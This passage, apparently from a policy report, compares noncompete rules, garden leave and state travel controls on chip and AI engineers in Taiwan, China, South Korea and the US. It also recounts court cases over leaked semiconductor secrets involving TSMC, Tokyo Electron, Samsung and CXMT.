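A UK researcher who resigns must usually serve a notice period, often of several months, and the employer can put them on garden leave during it. Any noncompete period starts afterwards, though many contracts shorten it by the time spent on garden leave. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some Google DeepMind staff in the UK had six-month noncompetes, some senior researchers had to wait a year, and some received pay while they waited. Google said it used the clauses selectively. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind research director who had moved to Microsoft, publicly urged researchers not to sign them.

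DeepMind also has researchers in California, who can resign and join a rival the next day. If people in both offices know a training method, a one-year noncompete in London protects it only until someone in Mountain View joins a rival. The clause gives more protection to work done only in London.

### The American states and the failed national rule

California bans noncompete clauses in employment contracts, "no matter how narrowly tailored", unless an exception applies. Since 2024, the state has treated these clauses as void wherever the worker signed them. A law that took effect in January 2026 also forbids most new contracts that make workers pay a fee or debt for leaving, though labs can still sue over stolen trade secrets.

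Washington State will soon join California in banning noncompete clauses. A law signed in March 2026 makes them void from June 30, 2027, including those already signed, according to the law firm Seyfarth. Employers must make reasonable efforts to tell the workers concerned by October 1, 2027. The state's existing law lets workers claim $5,000 or their actual losses, whichever is greater, so a clause can cost an employer money even if the employer never enforces it.

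The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer law, tried to do much the same nationwide. In April 2024 it issued a rule banning nearly all noncompetes, which it estimated would affect 30 million workers. A federal court in Texas set the rule aside that August, before it took effect. In September 2025, under a new chairman who had voted against the rule, the FTC voted 3–1 to drop its appeals. Ferguson and Holyoak (2025) objected in the *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* that the rule overrode the laws of all fifty states. The agency formally withdrew the rule on February 12, 2026, according to Orrick's *FTC revises three rules to conform with federal court decisions* (2026). It now challenges individual clauses that it considers anticompetitive, according to Paul Weiss' *FTC Shifts Approach to Non-Compete Enforcement*.

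The decision therefore stays with the states, and some employers discourage competition without forbidding it. Texas courts let them withhold an extra reward from a person who joins a competitor. In August 2026, a Texas appeal court ruled that a medical practice could withhold more than $428,000 from a doctor who had opened a rival clinic across the street. The doctor has asked the state's Supreme Court to review the case. Seyfarth stresses that the person must not have earned the reward yet, since a Texas court earlier refused to let an employer take back retention pay it had already handed over.

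### What a bar costs and how much it protects

The cost of a paid bar, in months of salary, is its length in months multiplied by the share of pay owed. The last column below assumes that the worker finds no other job during the bar.

| Bar | Share of pay | Employer pays | Worker goes without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 50% | 12 months' pay | 12 months' pay |
| 24 months | 30% | 7.2 months' pay | 16.8 months' pay |
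| 12 months | 50% | 6 months' pay | 6 months' pay |
| 12 months | 30% | 3.6 months' pay | 8.4 months' pay |
| 12 months of garden leave | 100% | 12 months' pay | Nothing |

Under Taiwan's minimum, a company must pay an employee half their monthly pay for each month of a noncompete, or 12 months' pay for a two-year one. The Chinese guidance now recommends the same rate for noncompetes longer than a year, so the 7.2-month figure falls below it. But Chinese courts have used 30% as the default when a contract doesn't mention compensation, and a company could still try to pay that little.

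A two-year noncompete at half pay costs the employer as much as a year of garden leave, when the worker stays on full salary but does not work. The year of leave protects the employer's secrets for half as long, but the worker loses no salary. Garden leave also gives the employer a reason to end the restriction early, because each extra month costs a full month's pay. An employer that pays nothing during a noncompete has little reason to ask any engineer for less than the longest term the courts will allow.

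Whether the second year is worth paying for depends on how quickly the knowledge goes stale. Suppose that the value of a training method halves every eight months, about as fast as better methods have been cutting the computing power that language models need, and that knowledge of a chip process takes five years to lose half its value. Both rates are only illustrative, but they give these results:

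| Value halves every | Left after 6 months | Left after 12 months | Left after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months (training method) | 59% | 35% | 13% |
| 5 years (chip process) | 93% | 87% | 76% |

The training method loses 65 percentage points of its value in the first year and only about 22 in the second, although at a constant rate of pay both years cost the same. That favours a bar of six to twelve months. The chip process keeps three-quarters of its value even after two years, so a bar delays the leak without making it much less harmful. The delay may still be worth two years of one engineer's salary to an employer that spent a billion dollars developing a process.

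How quickly an employee's knowledge loses value also depends on who is hiring. Micron competes with Samsung at the leading edge, so it would have little use for a design plan that Samsung had already turned into a product. A company several generations behind could learn from ten-year-old process notes. A two-year noncompete is therefore too long for some moves between leading firms and far too short for a move to a company that is well behind them.

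### Where a clause binds least

A former Samsung employee says in Νιάκα's report that ten years ago the company mainly worried about losing specialists to SK hynix and Micron, and that two-year noncompete clauses were a basic tool against this. Chinese memory makers are now competing for the same people, and the clauses work much less well against them.

A court order is hard to enforce against someone outside the court's reach. The SK hynix researcher subject to the 2024 order was working at Micron's headquarters in the United States. A Seoul judge can order daily payments, but collecting them is hard if the person has no assets in South Korea. Foreign courts are generally more willing to enforce a debt than an order forbidding someone to work. SK hynix, by contrast, has its headquarters and main factories in South Korea and could hardly ignore the Suwon court.

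The limits that make a noncompete clause fair can also make it easier for engineers to take their expertise abroad. Under Taiwanese law, a ban on any semiconductor job anywhere in the world would be unreasonable, but courts tend to enforce a two-year ban on joining a competitor in Taiwan, according to Winkler Partners' *Non-compete clauses in employment agreements*. A ban limited to Taiwan doesn't stop an engineer from taking a job in Shanghai.

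A rich employer can also treat the penalty as a hiring cost. Either of the two NAND designers would owe 5 million won a day for defying the Suwon order, or about $1 million in total from the day it was made until it expires in April 2027. Samsung Display's contract with an engineer surnamed Kim set a penalty of 225 million won, roughly $160,000. The Shenzhen laboratory that recruited ASML veterans offered signing bonuses starting at $420,000, more than twice Kim's penalty.

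Kim's case also shows how a rival can hide a hire. He led work on a core process for making OLED screens and left Samsung Display in January 2022. The company paid him 112.7 million won, about a year's salary, to stay away from competitors for two years. That August he joined a seven-person Chinese company that made parts for medical lasers and wasn't on the list in his agreement. Asia Economy's *Not Even Moved to a Competitor* reports that the court suspected he was really working for a rival. Someone with his career and salary seemed unlikely to have left for such a job, and Samsung Display found that he hadn't come to work for a week in May 2023. Kim said he'd had COVID-19 but gave the court no official medical proof.

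The court granted the order without requiring clear proof of where Kim worked, and told him to pay 5 million won for each day he violated it. Not requiring clear proof makes concealment harder, but it also lets a judge restrict someone on suspicion. Kim may have been telling the truth about the lasers. The court reasoned that if so, the order would do him little harm, since he could keep the job he said he had. That reasoning is fair as long as the order doesn't stop him from earning a living in some other way.

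China's guidance lets companies require people to report their work while a noncompete is in force, which gives an employer an early warning when someone doesn't reply. In *Employment 2025*, Liang, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe a Chinese dispute in which arbitrators treated a failure to report as a breach of the noncompete clause. The court that heard the case next also examined other evidence before deciding. That is the better approach, because people can innocently forget to file a report.

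An employer can withhold money more easily than it can collect a penalty abroad. Samsung reportedly pays departed executives their salaries for three years to discourage them from joining competitors. If the payments depend on staying away from competitors, Samsung can stop them without going to a foreign court. A state-funded recruiter can still outbid Samsung, but the payments raise the price of hiring the executive.

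Even an early win in court may come too late to protect a company's knowledge. In 2017, a Seoul court found that a former managing director of the LED maker Seoul Semiconductor had broken his noncompete clause. Winston & Strawn's *Global LED Manufacturer Alleges Half Billion-Dollar Theft and Industrial Espionage* (2018) reported that the company asked the police the following year to detain him and two subordinates on suspicion of passing designs to a Taiwanese rival. The two NAND designers had been at SK hynix for five months before the Suwon court ordered them to stop. The order could keep them from helping SK hynix for the rest of the noncompete period, but it couldn't take back anything they had already explained.

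### Should bans have a security exception?

California and Washington could exempt people with especially sensitive know-how from their bans on noncompete clauses. The case for an exemption is that trade secret law often takes effect too late. A lab may know that a departing researcher remembers an important method but have no evidence of misuse until a competitor has benefited. A noncompete clause would prevent the move while the secret was still valuable. The exemption could be limited to the few dozen people who know the most, with full pay, so it would affect other workers little.

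South Korea offers some evidence of how this might work, because its judges already give extra weight to national core technologies. In the Suwon order, the court used that reasoning to stop two people from moving between two South Korean companies. Samsung could have lost a commercial lead, but the technology would have stayed in the country. The argument that each additional company holding a secret gives foreign spies another target would justify blocking almost any job change. In California, where the leading labs recruit heavily from each other, employers would have a strong incentive to call ordinary competition a security problem.

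An exception to the limits on noncompetes would also be hardest to enforce in the cases that best justify it. An employer could easily find and sue a researcher who moves from one San Francisco lab to another, but not one who works in Shenzhen under a false name. The exception would probably mainly restrict lawful moves within the United States, with harm to wages and innovation that researchers have tried to measure.

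If a state adopts an exception anyway, it should cover only jobs with employers that a designated foreign government owns, finances or directs. It should also require full pay, set an end date based on the particular secret being protected, and let the worker appeal to someone outside the company. Even then, a lab would have to enforce the clause at its own expense against an opponent backed by a government. A public rule like the one for former US intelligence staff would work better, because public authorities can investigate and prosecute violations.

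For moves between American labs, employers already have a milder option. A California lab can ask a departing researcher to stay on the payroll for six months without access to new work, and the researcher can't help a competitor during that time. Six months' salary is little to pay if the secret is worth protecting. The researcher can refuse, so the lab may have to offer more.

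## State limits on travel, recruitment and work abroad

A noncompete clause binds only the person who signed it, and the former employer has to notice a breach and find a court that can act on it. A state can stop someone at the airport, fine a traveller who never signed anything, or prosecute a recruiter. It can also restrict people who have no employer to hold them back, such as founders who want to sell their company. Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from China to Singapore, agreed to sell itself to Meta for $2 billion. ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, reports that Chinese authorities barred two of the co-founders from leaving China while they investigated the sale, which Beijing later told Meta to unwind.

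### A trip from Taipei to Shanghai

The accelerator designer who left a state-funded project in June 2025 stays on Taiwan's roster until June 2028. Suppose she wants to spend a week in Shanghai in early 2027, where her cousin lives and a chip fair is being held.

Taiwan's legislature created the permit for "core tech" travel in 2022, and the requirement took effect in April 2023. *'Core tech' travel limits to start soon* (Hetherington, 2022) reports the reason given at the time by the Mainland Affairs Council, Taiwan's ministry for relations with China. The council said Chinese-funded firms kept posing as Hong Kong or other foreign companies to poach staff and steal technology.

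The agency that funded the designer's old project must submit the application for her, and her start-up has no part in it. She gives the agency a form with her dates, itinerary, hosts and a contact number in China. Under the permit regulation, *臺灣地區公務員及特定身分人員進入大陸地區許可辦法* (2025), the agency reviews her reasons, adds its opinion and files everything online at least seven working days before the trip. According to an official flow chart, weekends, the filing day and the day of departure don't count, so she needs to start about a week and a half ahead. Emergencies are exempt from the deadline.

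The decision then goes to a board that, under Article 9 of the Act on relations with the mainland, includes the Interior Ministry, the National Security Bureau, the Justice Ministry, the Mainland Affairs Council and other agencies concerned. The regulation doesn't specify what the board should consider, so the designer can't know whether the chip fair will help or hurt her case.

Her former colleagues who still work on the project can apply for only five reasons: to see a spouse or close relative who is registered as living in China, to deal with a relative's illness or death, to attend work-related exchanges or meetings, to go to an event for which their organisation has chosen or cleared them, or to change planes. Until December 2025, "close" included relatives of the fourth degree, such as cousins. According to the amendment's explanatory note, the limit is now the third degree, which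 still includes aunts. People who have left a project aren't restricted to these five reasons, so the designer may ask to see her cousin or go sightseeing. Current staff also can't enrol in a course in China.

The National Immigration Agency emails her the result and sends it to the airports and harbours. If she turns up for a Shanghai flight without approval, the agency's operating rules (2026) require officers to refuse her exit and give her a notice in Chinese and English. Officers make this check when somebody boards a flight or ship to mainland China. If she flew to Tokyo and travelled on to the mainland from there, she would get through the border but still break the law, and officials would have to find out afterwards.

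The fine for travelling without approval is NT$2 million to NT$10 million, or about US$65,000 to US$325,000 at the exchange rate Taipei Times used in 2023. That is a hundred times the fine for a senior civil servant with no access to secrets who commits the same offence. Transit counts too, even if the traveller never leaves the airport, so an engineer who changes planes in Shanghai on the way to Europe without approval can be fined.

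Within seven working days of coming home, the designer has to send the funding agency a report. In it she must state whether anyone pressed her for secrets or questioned her about her job, whether she met party, government or military figures she hadn't declared, and whether anyone offered her gifts, a post or further contact. Not filing the report can cost her up to NT$100,000. It is arguably the most useful part of the scheme because it could show the authorities how recruiters operate, although a traveller who has accepted an offer is unlikely to disclose that.

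The period is limited to three years for people on core-technology projects. The Act lets agencies extend it for former staff who handled state secrets, but not for the designer. She can also still meet a Chinese recruiter in Bangkok or take a job at a Chinese company's Singapore office. The permit makes it riskier to visit or work in mainland China, but does little to prevent recruitment or work for Chinese companies elsewhere.

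### Taiwan's campaign against recruiters

In 2021 Taiwan's labour ministry also barred recruitment platforms, headhunters and agencies, including foreign ones, from helping any company hire for jobs in China. Data Center Dynamics reports that the ministry's notice set higher fines for chip jobs. The ban applies only to intermediaries, so an engineer who answers a Chinese company's own advertisement does not violate it.

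Chinese companies need approval to operate in Taiwan, and many chip firms cannot get it. The law prohibits Chinese investment in chip design and requires a review for areas such as packaging, according to The Standard's *Taiwan investigates 17 Chinese firms for suspected poaching of high tech talent* (2026), a Reuters report. Companies that want Taiwanese designers therefore have a strong incentive to set up an unregistered office or pretend to be Taiwanese. Since 2022, the penalty for doing business without approval has been up to three years in prison. This offence is easier to prosecute than trade secret theft, because prosecutors can prove that an office was illegal without showing that anyone there received a secret.

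The Justice Ministry's Investigation Bureau now announces large coordinated raids about every half-year:

| Period of the raids | Chinese companies | Places searched | People questioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 15 to August 6, 2025 | 16 | 70 | 120 |
| March 2026 | 11 | 49 | 90 |
| July 13 to August 4, 2026 | 17 | 64 | 114 |

The latest raids involved 330 agents. The bureau named the chip equipment maker ACM Research Shanghai, the chip designers Goke Microelectronics and Actions Technology, and the battery supplier Zhuhai CosMX. None of them immediately responded to Reuters. Taipei Times reported that the March targets were hiring in chip design, AI and visual inspection.

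These figures count searches and interviews, so it is hard to tell from them how much poaching took place. When the bureau announced the 2025 raids, Taipei Times noted that prosecutors had filed no charges. StratNews Global's *Taiwan Probes Chinese Firms For Tech Talent Poaching* adds that a special task force had handled more than 100 such cases since late 2020. None of the three announcements included the number of engineers who had gone to work for the companies, which would be the best measure of the damage.

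### How China moved from reports to permission

China has long controlled the travel of people who work for the state. State-owned companies keep their senior executives' passports, and prominent university researchers and nuclear scientists also face limits. Employees of private companies had mostly not faced such controls, though some AI engineers had to report trips abroad to the authorities, without necessarily needing permission.

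In 2025 Chinese authorities told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States but did not ban such trips, according to a Wall Street Journal report that ThePrint cites. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that some founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed approval before any trip abroad. The sources said agencies were choosing people for their importance to the country, regardless of rank or employer. The industry ministry and both companies did not comment.

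The travel limits were then extended to families. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, relays a Bloomberg report of September 28 that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed permission to travel, even for short trips. The report's sources expected the list to grow. Requiring approval for families makes sense if the fear is that executives will emigrate, since few people would leave for good without their children. But it restricts people who know no secrets and may not even know what their parent or spouse works on.

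No published rule appears to set out this approval system. Nobody outside the government can say how many people it covers, which office decides, how long a decision takes or how someone gets off the list. For an engineer, this uncertainty may matter more than the regulation that has drawn the most attention.

### What the September 2026 regulation allows

On July 31, 2026, Premier Li Qiang signed a 19-article regulation on leaving and entering China, which took effect on September 15. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) prints the key articles in Chinese and English. Article 4 lets officials stop a Chinese citizen from leaving on three grounds:

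| What the person did | Who decides | Length of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Served administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | 6 months to 3 years after the penalty ends |
| Broke the law abroad in a way that endangers national security and interests | A central government department, or the home province after checks | 6 months to 3 years after returning |
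| Violated export-control, technology-trade or other rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another central department | None stated |

The third ground, the one aimed at technical experts, requires both a violation and a possible danger to security. Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, conclude that officials can't use it against people merely because of their occupation or employer. On that reading, officials can't impose this kind of ban on a DeepSeek researcher who has broken no rule.

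The conditions are weaker than they look. The article doesn't require a court or separate proceeding to establish the violation, so the department that suspects an engineer may also decide whether a violation occurred. "May endanger" doesn't require actual harm. The rules on technology exports also cover much more than smuggling. Song and Guan advise companies to consider whether remote access, cloud storage or a conversation could count as a transfer. An engineer who answers a former classmate's question on a video call could break a rule without realizing it.

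The lack of a time limit is odd. Someone who crosses the border illegally faces a ban of at most three years, while an engineer who emails a controlled design abroad faces one with no stated end. Flexibility may be justified, because some secrets lose their value in months and others keep it for a decade. But Article 4 doesn't require officials to review the ban at fixed intervals, as a rule based on that reasoning would.

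The regulation also doesn't replace the government's older powers. Since 2013, Article 12 of the Exit and Entry Administration Law has let central departments stop citizens from leaving if their departure may endanger national security and interests, even without a violation. Officials who can't satisfy the new conditions could still use Article 12, so the new article might restrain them less than Song and Guan's reading suggests. Its main effect may be to make clearer to engineers and companies what kind of behaviour the government is concerned about. The Chongqing government's *Prohibited Exit Situations* (2026) lists the more ordinary grounds for stopping someone from leaving, such as criminal charges, unsettled civil cases and unpaid wages.

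Article 6 requires the department that imposes a ban to tell the person in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis for it, and how to seek redress. The department need not do so if notice could affect national security, a criminal investigation or "similar matters". That exception could easily cover most technology bans, since they are imposed because of a threat to technological security. A person without notice would probably discover the ban at passport control and have no document to challenge. Seeking redress is awkward even with notice, because under China's general law on administrative review, a request to reconsider a ministry's decision goes back to the same ministry.

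### Reassurances and worries

The immigration administration says the regulation won't affect tourism, family visits, study or business trips, according to Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026). The state-run newspaper accuses some foreign media of misreading the rules and points out that the United States can refuse a passport to someone whose activities abroad are likely to seriously damage national security. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes similar assurances from the internet regulator.

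The promise that the regulation won't affect normal travel is probably true for the great majority of travellers, and the text of Article 4 supports it. It is less reassuring for chip or AI specialists, whose normal business travel may consist of discussing technology with foreigners. The separate approval system also affects people who haven't been accused of anything, so they may be unable to travel normally even if the promise about the regulation holds.

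Worry has spread well beyond specialists. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), a reposted Globe and Mail report, quotes Miles Zheng, a Beijing resident who felt no panic until his social media filled with warnings about September 15. Foreign businesses were also alarmed. A company that invites a Chinese engineer to its head office for a month now has to consider whether she has ever broken a technology-trade rule and whether the visit itself might break one. Song and Guan recommend that, before technical staff travel, companies keep written records and set clear limits on what the staff may discuss. They also recommend an early review for anyone planning to join an overseas competitor. These measures would help an honest engineer, but they would also give her employer a say over her next job.

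Foreigners face similar but weaker limits. CISTEC (2026), a Japanese centre for trade controls, notes that Article 4 applies only to Chinese citizens, but the older law can stop foreigners from leaving if they are criminal suspects or if another law or regulation bars their exit. Officers checking travellers' identity and reasons for travel may also ask for electronic data, and travellers must cooperate. A Japanese engineer would therefore do well to leave a laptop containing design files at home.

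Taiwanese engineers are in an especially difficult position because Beijing regards Taiwan's people as Chinese citizens. The day before the regulation took effect, Taiwan's Mainland Affairs Council listed chip and high-tech staff among five groups at risk (Focus Taiwan, 2026). A spokesperson for Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office had said that Taiwan residents needn't worry. If the accelerator designer travels to Shanghai, Taipei may stop her from leaving Taiwan, and Beijing could, at least in principle, stop her from returning.

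### South Korea's plan to watch engineers' trips

South Korea chose to monitor engineers' travel without requiring them to get permission. In February 2022, the industry ministry announced a roster of engineers in 12 sectors, including chips, displays, batteries and robotics. Under the plan described in KED Global's *S. Korea to track engineers' travel to control tech leaks* (2022), companies and research institutes would register their core engineers, including foreigners, and the government could check their border crossings in cases of severe technology leaks.

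Under privacy law, the ministry couldn't look up someone's trips without consent, so companies had to ask each engineer to agree. A ministry official said that companies had asked for controls, but many were reluctant to hand over engineers' names. A list of a chipmaker's best engineers is itself a trade secret, and some firms don't let staff in one department know who works in another. If someone stole the ministry's database, foreign recruiters could use it to decide which engineers to approach.

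Engineers objected that the plan treated them as potential criminals. Choi Joon-sun, a law professor at Sungkyunkwan University, warned that it could become an excuse for monitoring private citizens. A lawyer expected the plan to put off foreign recruits, whom employers would have to warn about the tracking.

A narrower version of the idea survived as the border-crossing requests that Shin & Kim list among the duties for national strategic technologies. There is no public count of how many engineers have agreed or how often officials have looked up a trip, so it is unclear whether the procedure is used much.

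Even with full consent, travel data is weak evidence by itself. An engineer who flies to Shanghai four times in a year could be negotiating a job or visiting a girlfriend. The records are more useful when there is another reason for suspicion, such as a company finding that the engineer copied files just before a trip. The authorities need a separate travel ban under immigration law to stop a suspect from leaving.

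### Americans who work for Chinese chip plants

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the work that chip engineers may do for certain Chinese plants, whether they work in Shanghai or by video from Texas, but it doesn't ask them to report where they travel. The Commerce Department's rule applies to "US persons", which covers citizens, permanent residents, people with asylum or refugee status, American companies and anyone physically in the United States.

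A US person needs a licence to support the development or production of advanced chips in China. The original rule defined these as logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, DRAM at 18 nanometres and below, and NAND flash with at least 128 layers. Support includes shipping, servicing or helping to arrange the supply of equipment and materials. The rule made US citizenship enough to require a licence for this work, even when the goods had no American parts or technology. Before, an American in Wuhan could usually service a Japanese machine without involving US export law.

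The restriction on people took effect on October 12, five days after Commerce released it. ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers while it studied the text. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 senior executives with US citizenship at 16 listed Chinese chip companies. They had to work out quickly whether they could keep doing their jobs. Commerce later explained that purely administrative work didn't count as support.

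In October 2023 the department rewrote the rule to exempt individual Americans who work for companies based in the United States or a group of allied countries, unless a company in China or another arms-embargoed country owns most of the employer. The change allowed Americans at ASML to return to work that the firm's licences permitted. The department also extended the rule to Macau and other arms-embargoed countries, and excluded packaging and testing that don't change how advanced a chip is. In December 2024 it replaced the 18-nanometre test for DRAM with measures such as the size of a memory cell.

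An American process engineer who works for a Chinese company in Shanghai needs a licence to improve the yield of a 7-nanometre line. Commerce will presumably refuse it, because its policy for Chinese-owned plants is a presumption of denial. If she transfers to a building that makes only 28-nanometre chips, this rule lets her carry on. A Chinese colleague can do the 7-nanometre job without a US licence, even if both learned the trade at the same American firm.

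The rule has no end date, but a person can escape it by ceasing to be a US person. Gerald Yin, founder of the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, was an American citizen when the rule came out, and the company's annual report for 2024 listed him as a Chinese national. A passport-based rule can push the people it targets to commit more firmly to the other side. But few engineers will give up American citizenship for a job, and the prospect of up to 20 years in prison for a wilful violation matters to anyone who hopes to return to the United States.

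### Notice, appeal and an end date

| Scheme | Legal basis | Notice to the person | Way to challenge it | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan: travel permit | Act of the legislature and published regulations | On joining the roster and after each decision | Ordinary administrative appeal, then the courts | Work on the project plus three years |
| China: prior approval for AI and chip staff | No published rule | Reportedly direct from officials | None known | Unknown |
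| China: technology exit ban | State Council regulation | Written, with a broad security exception | The notice must name the avenues | No stated limit |
| South Korea: travel lookups | Act on strategic industries | A request for consent | Refusing consent, under the 2022 plan | No bar on travel |
| United States: support for advanced chip plants | Commerce regulations under a 2018 Act | The published rule | Appeal within Commerce; little court review | As long as the person is a US person |

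Taiwan's permit rule is the fairest of those that can stop a trip, because the designer knows that she is on the roster, which technology put her there and when she comes off it. It would be fairer if the board had to follow published criteria. The American rule is stricter about work but leaves people free to travel, and an engineer can read it before accepting a job. China's two systems give officials the most discretion, so travellers have the least certainty. That probably makes the systems harder to evade, but it also gives a talented student a reason to leave early, before the government notices her.

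None of the four governments appears to publish figures that show how these powers work in practice. Taiwan announces its raids, but not how many core-technology staff have applied to visit China or how many the board has refused. China has not released figures on how many people need approval, how many it has refused or how many bans it has imposed under the new regulation. The public learns of individual cases from press reports, such as those about the Manus founders. The US Commerce Department reports on export licences in general, but does not publish a regular count of Americans who sought permission to work for Chinese plants. Taiwan could most easily publish the missing figures, because nearly every application already goes through one online system and a yearly count of requests, refusals and successful appeals would reveal no secrets.

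## How known leaks happened and how they were found

Governments publish few figures on how these rules work, but trials and lawsuits document detected leaks in detail. The table compares four disputes over chip and AI secrets. Everything in the last column is an allegation, except the ruling and the rules that applied.

| | TSMC and Tokyo Electron | Samsung and CXMT | Google and Linwei Ding | xAI and OpenAI |
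|---|---|---|---|---|
| What left | Photographs of data on the 2-nanometre process | A recipe for 18-nanometre DRAM | More than 14,000 pages on AI chips and data centres | Source code and training methods |
| Route | Favours for a former colleague at a supplier | Well-paid, disguised recruitment to China | Copying files while secretly working for Chinese start-ups | Job changes |
| Rules that applied | Confidentiality duties; Taiwan's National Security Act | Confidentiality duties; South Korea's law on core technology | Employment agreement and code of conduct | Confidentiality duties, but no enforceable noncompete clause |
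| Warning from a personnel rule | None known | None known | None; he declared nothing | None known |
| How the firm or police found out | TSMC noticed irregularities | Police came across photographs in another case | An outsider told Google about a public pitch | xAI's own checks |
| Time from first copying to discovery | About 23 months | About six years | About 19 months | A few weeks |
| Result | Two to ten years in prison; supplier fined | Five years for one defendant on appeal; other cases continue | Almost a year in prison; he is appealing | Judge dismissed claims against OpenAI |

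### Favours for a TSMC supplier

Chen Li-ming worked on yield at one of TSMC's plants before taking a marketing job at the Taiwanese unit of Tokyo Electron, which sells TSMC chipmaking machines. He wanted his new employer to supply more of the machines on TSMC's most advanced production lines. According to 香港中通社's *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026), from August 2023 he repeatedly asked Wu Ping-chun, Ko Yi-ping and other former colleagues to open internal files on their work laptops, then photographed the screens with his phone. Prosecutors said the pictures helped Tokyo Electron evaluate and improve its etching equipment.

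Another engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, had no permission to use the database. Between May 2024 and June 2025, Chen Wei-chieh logged in with a colleague's account without the colleague's knowledge, photographed confidential data and sent the pictures to Chen Li-ming.

Few of the usual personnel rules address a leak like this. Taiwan's travel permit covers trips to mainland China, but these secrets went to a Japanese company's office in Taiwan. A typical noncompete clause stops an engineer from joining a rival chipmaker, not a toolmaker. Side-job reporting would have helped only if Wu and Ko had considered favours for an old colleague to be outside work. Chip engineers regularly talk to their suppliers, so contact with Tokyo Electron wasn't suspicious in itself.

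TSMC noticed irregularities during an internal investigation and reported them to the authorities on July 8, 2025. Prosecutors investigated later that month and charged Chen Li-ming, Wu and Ko in August, but didn't charge Chen Wei-chieh until January 2026. A log of those sessions would have shown the colleague's name, which may be why that part of the leak took longer to emerge.

*Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) reports that on April 27, 2026, the court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years, Chen Wei-chieh to six, Wu to three and Ko to two. Prosecutors had asked for 14 years for Chen Li-ming, nine for Wu and seven for Ko. A Tokyo Electron employee, Lu Yi-yin, received a suspended ten-month sentence for destroying evidence, which she had admitted, according to *台積電洩密案 2前工程師各判10年、6年定讞* (謝, 2026). Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected appeals by the two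 Chens on July 30. Wu and Ko had not appealed, and 香港中通社 described the whole case as final.

The court also fined Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese unit NT$150 million (about $4.7 million), more than the NT$120 million prosecutors had requested. The unit can have the fine suspended by paying TSMC NT$100 million and the treasury the rest. It was the first company to face charges under the parts of the National Security Act that protect core technologies. Prosecutors argued that it had not supervised Chen Li-ming adequately or done enough to prevent the offence. Investigators found TSMC material still in its cloud storage. Tokyo Electron said after the first charges that it had found no evidence of a leak to third parties.

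Holding the supplier liable addresses a weakness that TSMC can't fix by itself, because TSMC can monitor its own laptops but only Tokyo Electron can check what its new marketing employee is storing on Tokyo Electron's systems.

### Twelve notebook pages from Samsung

The leak from Samsung to the Chinese memory maker CXMT took much longer to surface. *"100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다* (채, 2026) relays an account by the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo that centres on Jeon, a 28-year Samsung veteran. His job was to estimate the cost of factory equipment. An interpreter for CXMT's technology chief recruited him to manage equipment investment in Hefei, China. CXMT offered Samsung's engineers at least double their old salaries after tax, and reportedly guaranteed some of them up to 3 billion won, about $2 million.

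According to Jeon, CXMT's first recipe plan for 18-nanometre DRAM was poor. It improved after an engineer surnamed Park, who had worked on Samsung's version, joined the company. Investigators found that Park had copied process information by hand onto 12 notebook pages in September 2016. Software that blocks downloads or printing can't prevent copying by hand. With Park on the team, CXMT quickly completed a plan of 615 steps and hardly changed their order afterwards.

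CXMT took care to hide what it was doing. Executives used the code name "Yellow Mountain" for Samsung, and some South Korean staff joined through a fertiliser company or travelled to Hefei via other cities. Jeon confirmed in court that staff had instructions to assume that Samsung and South Korea's intelligence service were always nearby. Anyone arrested or barred from travelling was to send four heart symbols on WeChat. South Korea wasn't yet tracking engineers' trips, and announced its plan to do so in 2022.

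The police found the leak by accident that same year, while investigating the theft of another company's technology for depositing thin films on wafers. That investigation led them to Kim, a former Samsung manager who had run CXMT's first development team. On a server, they found a PowerPoint file containing photographs of Samsung's recipe plan. Park later complained to Jeon that Kim had ignored a warning not to take pictures. If Kim had listened, the police might never have known about the notebook. Park is still on the run in China and is wanted for arrest under an Interpol notice.

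The discovery didn't stop CXMT from using the process. CXMT began mass production of 18-nanometre DRAM in 2023, and prosecutors estimate that the leak cost Samsung 5 trillion won, about $3.5 billion, in sales in 2024 alone. That estimate comes from one side of the case, and it's hard to know how well CXMT would have done without the leaked process.

The court that sentenced Jeon to seven years in April 2026 doubted that Samsung had paid its staff enough for keeping its secrets, and counted this in his favour. On October 22, the Seoul High Court reduced the sentence to five years. *'CXMT 유출 혐의' 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고* (이, 2026) reports that the judges gave him credit for testifying in related trials and accepted that he had collected investment data but had not worked directly on development. Both sides had seven days to appeal to the Supreme Court. Kim's case is also unfinished. An appeal court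 had given Kim six years, but in February the Supreme Court sent the case back because the judges had not ruled separately on acquiring, using and passing on the secrets.

Most of the other defendants say they didn't know that anybody had stolen the recipe plan. They say the South Korean engineers developed the process by pooling their experience and memories. Jeon similarly argued at his first trial that engineers could reproduce the plan from memory, but on appeal he said this was impossible. By then he was apologising and hoping for a shorter sentence, so his change of mind isn't strong evidence of what engineers can remember.

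Prosecutors pointed out that CXMT's plan had grown from 536 steps to 615 after it hired a specialist in ion implantation, which embeds charged atoms in silicon. A stolen document could explain the increase, but so could an expert who looked at the plan and knew which steps were missing. In 2018 CXMT ordered all the equipment for its target capacity at once, for 1.5 trillion won, and Jeon testified that no company would do that without a proven recipe. The handwritten pages and the photographs are much better evidence than either inference, and without them a court would find it very difficult to separate theft from know-how.

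### Linwei Ding's undeclared companies

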